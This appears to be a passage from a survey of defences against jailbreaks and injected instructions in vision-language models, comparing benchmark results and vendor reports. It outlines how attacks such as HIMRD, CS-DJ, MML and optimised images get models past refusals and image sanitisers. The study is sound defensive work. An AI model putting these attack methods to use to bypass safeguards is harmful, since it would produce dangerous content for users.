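Like the Reflector, these checks miss faint noise whose only effect is to make an agent misdescribe an image. The agent then passes on the false description in a properly signed message. Labelling the image as untrusted does not help if the agent's job is to describe outside images. Yocam and colleagues' defence likewise protects actions but not the summaries that agents write. A robust encoder can correct the description itself, at least for perturbations close to those it was trained on.

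Both defences could in principle work against infectious images. These images exploit the CLIP encoder that agents use to choose images, so a robust version of the encoder might slow the spread, but Ma and colleagues did not try one. Their attacks also included perturbations of 32/255 and altered image borders, far outside the 4/255 budget used to train FARE-4. FLP checks for repetitive behaviour, so it does not require knowledge of the size or position of the change.

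The provenance framework might benefit from a robust encoder too. Its visual sanitiser uses CLIP to look for hidden content, and an attacker could add noise that makes a suspicious patch appear normal to the sanitiser.

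## Tests by outsiders and attacks the defences never saw

Most results so far come from the people who designed the defence being tested. They chose the attacks, the questions, the judge and the settings for rival methods, and any of these choices can make a defence look better than it is. Outside comparisons avoid some of this bias, but *MMJ-Bench* and *OmniSafeBench-MM*, which compare the most defences, include no model trained on attacked inputs. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes existing safety evaluations as fragmented.

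### MMJ-Bench, an early comparison

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks and four defences on six small open models, including LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL. Every attack used the same 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. Of the four defences, only VLGuard changes the model's weights. AdaShield adds a safety prompt, and JailGuard compares the model's answers across several altered copies of the input. CIDER removes noise from the image and checks how much this changes the image's similarity to the request.

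With VLGuard, no attack succeeded against LLaVA-1.5 or LLaVA-1.6, and both models' scores on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary image questions, rose slightly. VLGuard helped Qwen-VL much less, lowering FigStep's success rate only from 42% to 33%. CIDER and JailGuard lowered the MM-Vet scores of all six models, probably because they mistook many harmless inputs for attacks. The optimised version of AdaShield roughly halved LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score, from 30.6 to 15.2, although Weng and colleagues conclude that it does little or no harm to normal performance.

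The measured success rate also depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4 counted 84% of the undefended LLaVA-1.5's answers to FigStep as successful attacks, while a classifier from HarmBench counted 50.5% of the same answers. Weng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 counted any description of the harmful words in the image, whereas the classifier required an answer to the request. A low success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the task. InstructBLIP, for example, often just repeated the words in the image.

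### OmniSafeBench-MM

By December 2025, outside testing covered many more attacks and much stronger models. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) brought together 13 attacks and 15 defences, with harmful requests in 50 categories, phrased as questions, commands or statements. The abstract mentions 18 models, but the main results cover 13.

Instead of labelling each answer as safe or unsafe, Jia and colleagues score its harmfulness (H) from 1 to 10, how well it does what the user asked (A) from 1 to 5, and its level of detail (D) from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if

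$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3$$

An answer with scores of 6, 4 and 2 is harmful and does what the user asked, but is too vague to count as a jailbreak. This strict rule helps explain why FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is only 15.5% here. The separate scores also help interpret long answers that are harmless. GPT-5's answers to FigStep were the most detailed of the ten models in the main comparison, averaging 3.70 for detail but only 1.76 for harmfulness. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases could have counted many of them as jailbreaks.

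The table gives attack success rates (%) for FigStep and three newer black-box attacks. HIMRD splits a harmful request between the image and the text, CS-DJ distracts the model with a collage of other pictures, and MML disguises the harmful content so the model has to decode it.

| Model, no added defence | FigStep | HIMRD | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
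| Qwen3-VL, open 30B version | 30.9 | 7.5 | 38.1 | 34.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 51.3 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.7 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 is by far the least capable model in the table, yet it has the lowest rates for CS-DJ and MML, probably because it cannot follow such complicated inputs. Developers tested most of the published defences on LLaVA-1.5 or models of similar ability, so those tests cannot show whether a defence would stop attacks that work only on more capable models.

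### How the defences compared

Thirteen of the 15 defences work outside the model, and Jia and colleagues tested them on GPT-4o. These are the attack success rates (%) for six of them:

| Defence on GPT-4o | FigStep | HIMRD | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 56.6 |
| AdaShield | 1.3 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 37.9 |
| JailGuard | 9.1 | 10.1 | 3.1 | 56.1 |
| CIDER | 9.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 55.5 |
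| Llama Guard 4 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 21.6 | 55.7 |
| QGuard | 2.6 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 0.1 |
| MLLM-Protector | 4.6 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 0.3 |

None of the 13 defences brought all four rates below 10%. Most did little against MML, perhaps because the harmful content is hard to recognise until the model has decoded it. MLLM-Protector checks the model's answer, where the disguise no longer helps the attacker. This explanation is incomplete, because ShieldLM also checks answers and MML still succeeded against it 56.3% of the time. Even so, Jia and colleagues describe ShieldLM's rates as consistently low.

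The results support combining checkers with different weaknesses. If CIDER and QGuard were used together and either could block a request, each of the four attacks would succeed at most 3.2% of the time, but a false alarm from either would also block a harmless request. CIDER alone cut LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 30.6 to 19.1 in MMJ-Bench. The main OmniSafeBench-MM results do not show how much any defence reduces a model's usefulness.

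The other two defences work inside the model, and Jia and colleagues tested them on LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate from 15.5% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.2% to 1.2%. CoCa, which adjusts the probabilities of the model's next token, cut HIMRD's rate to 0.3%. CS-DJ and MML almost never worked on the undefended model, so they barely test either defence. MML succeeded slightly more often with VLGuard, rising from 0.7% to 1.1% in the paper's table and from 0.9% to 1.7% in its text. Jia and colleagues suggest that VLGuard may have created a new weakness, but such a small and inconsistently reported increase is weak evidence.

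None of the 15 defences in OmniSafeBench-MM trains the model on attacked inputs or gives it a robust encoder, so the benchmark has no results for FARE, ΔCLIP, SafeMLLM, ProEAT or the preference methods. Jia and colleagues report its five white-box attacks only against an undefended MiniGPT-4, where they succeeded 15% to 63% of the time. MMJ-Bench mentions adversarial training as a possible defence but does not test it.

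### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

In both comparisons, the image attacks on defended models had not been optimised against those defences. This can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds, as results for ImgJP show. ImgJP optimises one image to make a model agree to harmful requests. For MMJ-Bench, Weng and colleagues optimised the image against three MiniGPT models, and it never succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard. For the SafeMLLM paper, Yin and colleagues optimised the image against that same defended model, and it succeeded 88% of the time.

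The MMJ-Bench image was weak even without a defence. According to the HarmBench classifier, ImgJP succeeded 42.1% of the time on average across the six undefended models, compared with 39.9% for the same requests with a blank image. On the 7B MiniGPT-4, one of the models used to make the ImgJP image, the blank image succeeded more often (60.5% against 51%). VLGuard's zero therefore shows that it teaches LLaVA to refuse harmful typed requests that come with an image, but it is little evidence of how well VLGuard resists images optimised to defeat it.

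A fixed collection of attacks usually contains ones that worked on earlier models, so a new defence may block them all and still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody has looked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Astra may well be much more robust, but the comparison favours it because the prompts targeted its predecessors. OpenAI notes that it expected the older models to score low.

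OpenAI warned that its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.2 "overrepresent robustness" because they cover only known attacks. The test examples also came from the same data as the training examples, so the tests could not measure how the model would handle new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks can bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

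### Why robustness may not carry over to new images

Even when the attack stays the same, a defence may protect some kinds of image better than others. Dong, Liu and colleagues investigated one possible cause in *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, a paper from the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference. They gave the same attacked ImageNet photographs to a small CLIP classifier and a larger one that TeCoA had made robust, and trained the small one to match the larger one's probabilities for each class.

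An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct class in the easiest way. For a photograph of a cat, that may nearly always mean making it look like a similar animal. The small model then learns how the large one behaves near the boundary between cats and that animal, but little about its other boundaries. A targeted attack pushes the photograph towards a chosen class, such as "horse" or "bus", so using different targets reveals more of the large model's behaviour.

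Dong and colleagues compared the two types of attack on ImageNet and on three datasets that the small model had not trained on. These contain scenes, flowers and small photographs of everyday objects. The table gives accuracy (%), with attacks of 2/255 for the attacked images:

| Attack used in training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | New datasets, clean | New datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
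| Untargeted | 53.4 | 29.1 | 51.1 | 16.9 |
| Targeted | 50.9 | 25.9 | 53.3 | 20.6 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | 59.3 | 36.6 | 55.7 | 24.7 |

Untargeted training protects better on ImageNet and targeted training on the new datasets, though the differences are only three to four points. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would therefore choose untargeted training, whose protection transfers less well.

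Dong and colleagues' own method makes ten attacked versions of each photograph and pushes them towards different classes. It numbers the classes from 1 to C and defines two quantities:

$$F_1 = \sum_{c=1}^{C} c \cdot p_c, \quad F_2 = C - F_1$$

Here $p_c$ is the small model's probability for class c, so $F_1$ is the average class number the model predicts. Each version has its own weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which sum to 1. The attack is designed mainly to minimise the larger of $w_1F_1$ and $w_2F_2$. Other terms in its objective reward making both models wrong.

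With three classes and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the larger product is smallest when $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 2$, because both products are then 2/3. This pushes the image towards class 1. Reversing the weights gives $F_1 = 2$, which pushes the image towards class 2. But an average of 2 could also come from an even split between classes 1 and 3, so the method spreads out the attacks without guaranteeing a different class for each.

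The benefit seems to depend on having several attacks per photograph. Averaged over ImageNet and 14 other datasets, the small model classified 35.7% of attacked images correctly when trained on ten versions of each photograph, 32.2% when trained on one, and 32.4% after plain untargeted training. Each pass over the training data took 99 minutes with ten versions and 55 minutes with one.

These results may help explain why ImageNet-trained encoders such as FARE lose so much accuracy on unfamiliar images, since FARE's training attack is also untargeted. However, FARE's attack moves the embedding away from the original without using class labels, so the explanation may not fully apply. Dong and colleagues also use "out-of-distribution" to mean new image datasets. This comparison used only small pixel perturbations as attacks, so it does not show how well either kind of training protects against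 patches or printed words.

### Larger budgets and attacks on text

Dong and colleagues retrained FARE and TeCoA on a small CLIP encoder for comparison with their own method. They had an interest in the outcome, but this is still an outside test of how the two older methods handle a stronger attack. On the same 15 datasets, FARE's accuracy fell from 30.9% under the 2/255 attack used in training to 12.4% at 4/255, and TeCoA's fell from 27.3% to 11.2%. Doubling the perturbation budget therefore cut each method's accuracy under attack by about 60%.

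Attacking the text instead of the image reversed the order of the two methods. With no attack, FARE scored 56.7% and TeCoA 48.8%. Under BERT-Attack, which replaces words in the text, FARE scored 35.5% and TeCoA 37.1%. FARE also scored slightly lower than TeCoA under a second text attack. Neither method trains the text encoder, but TeCoA trains the image encoder to match images with class phrases, which may make small changes to those phrases less harmful. In two attacks on image and text together, FARE scored higher under one and TeCoA under the other.

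All the pixel attacks in these comparisons limit the largest change to any pixel. They therefore add no evidence on ℓ2 perturbations or visible patches beyond the earlier results from *X-Transfer Attacks*. It is still unknown how well adversarially pre-trained encoders withstand either kind of attack inside a complete multimodal model.

### Misleading words in images

Outside evidence on typographic attacks suggests that resisting noise and resisting words in an image need different methods. In *SCAM*, the LLaVA model gained nothing from a more word-resistant encoder and did worse on other benchmarks. A prompt meant to make the model safer did not help either. The encoder experiment used only one small language model and two encoders, without tuning the training settings, so a better result might be possible.

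Recent work has concentrated on the parts of CLIP that process written words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the attention heads responsible without labelled examples, then suppress their effect when the model is in use. They tested five versions of CLIP on four typographic benchmarks. The method improved results by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general images by at most 1%.

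*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a similar method to the encoders of complete multimodal models. It reports substantial gains on RIO-Bench, which tests whether misleading words in an image affect answers to questions about that image.

Neither method involves adversarial training. They also address a different problem from FigStep, because the words in these tests mislead the model about what an image shows rather than ask for anything harmful. Suppressing written words also makes the model less useful to someone who wants it to read a receipt, and accuracy on general images does not measure this loss.

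### Sound and video

MMJ-Bench and OmniSafeBench-MM test models only with text and still images, so their results don't cover sound or video, even for models that accept both. Research on attacks has a similar imbalance. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogue, only four target video specifically, and only seven use no visual input.

A defence for still images may not transfer to video, because the attacker can change many frames and spread a harmful request across them. An audio encoder is usually a separate network, so making CLIP robust does not protect it. A defence that trains the language model to refuse is more likely to carry over, but its developers would need to test it.

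### What a sound adaptive test includes

An adaptive test lets the attacker optimise against the complete defended system, including any image filters and checkers. If the defence adds random noise, the attack should average over many samples of that noise. The attacker should also be able to switch from adversarial noise to printed words, or to change the image and text together. Otherwise, the defence may pass the test but remain vulnerable to other attacks.

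The testers then need to show that their attack is strong. They can run it on the undefended model, compare its results with those from a blank image, and keep adding steps until the success rate stops rising. In the targeted tests of FARE, 500 steps were far too few.

Repeated attempts matter too, because a real attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

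$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^{15} \approx 8.6\%$$

after 15 attempts, and about 45% after 100. In its multi-turn jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe help in every attempt. The attackers adjust their strategy to the model's answers, and OpenAI did not use them to generate training data. This makes the test stronger evidence of generalisation than one with familiar attackers.

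Testers should score refusals, misunderstandings and harmful answers separately, and check for excessive refusals with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Even then, a failed attack does not prove that a defence works, because a better attack may exist. Someone is more likely to look for one if people other than the developers run the test.

### What companies report about current models

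OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images, and reports that it generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a small, statistically insignificant decline in the hate category. These tests resemble MM-SafetyBench more than the pixel attacks used against FARE, because they measure whether the model recognises a harmful combination of image and text. They do not show how Astra would respond to an image optimised against it.

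OpenAI reports Gray Swan's results for injected instructions. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks that place malicious instructions in content an agent reads while coding, using tools or operating a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures combine all three settings and do not isolate instructions that arrive in images.

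In OpenAI's own injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is an average over single queries, which partly explains why it looks so much better than the Gray Swan result. Astra's training included adversarial training against a model that writes malicious instructions. SafeMLLM and ProEAT use the same basic idea but find their attacks with gradients.

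Newer models do not always do better on safety tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. This result is for harmful requests in general, not attacks through images.

Google has emphasised injection. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family at that point and uses an agent that summarises emails as its example. Jia and colleagues later found that MML jailbroke Gemini 2.5 Flash 50.7% of the time. Both can be true, because resisting injection and refusing harmful requests are different abilities.

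These results are hard to relate to the published defences. FARE, SafeMLLM and ProEAT were developed on small open models, whose weights were available for retraining and gradient attacks. Outsiders can neither retrain GPT-6 Astra nor attack it through gradients. They can optimise an attack image on an open model and try it on a closed one, but if it fails, the closed model may still be vulnerable to an image optimised against its own weights.

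Stronger open models offer a partial solution. Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V have public weights, and Jia and colleagues found that black-box attacks often succeed against both. Researchers could apply the published defences to these models and run white-box attacks on the defended versions to test whether the gains on LLaVA-1.5 hold for models that can follow more complicated attacks.
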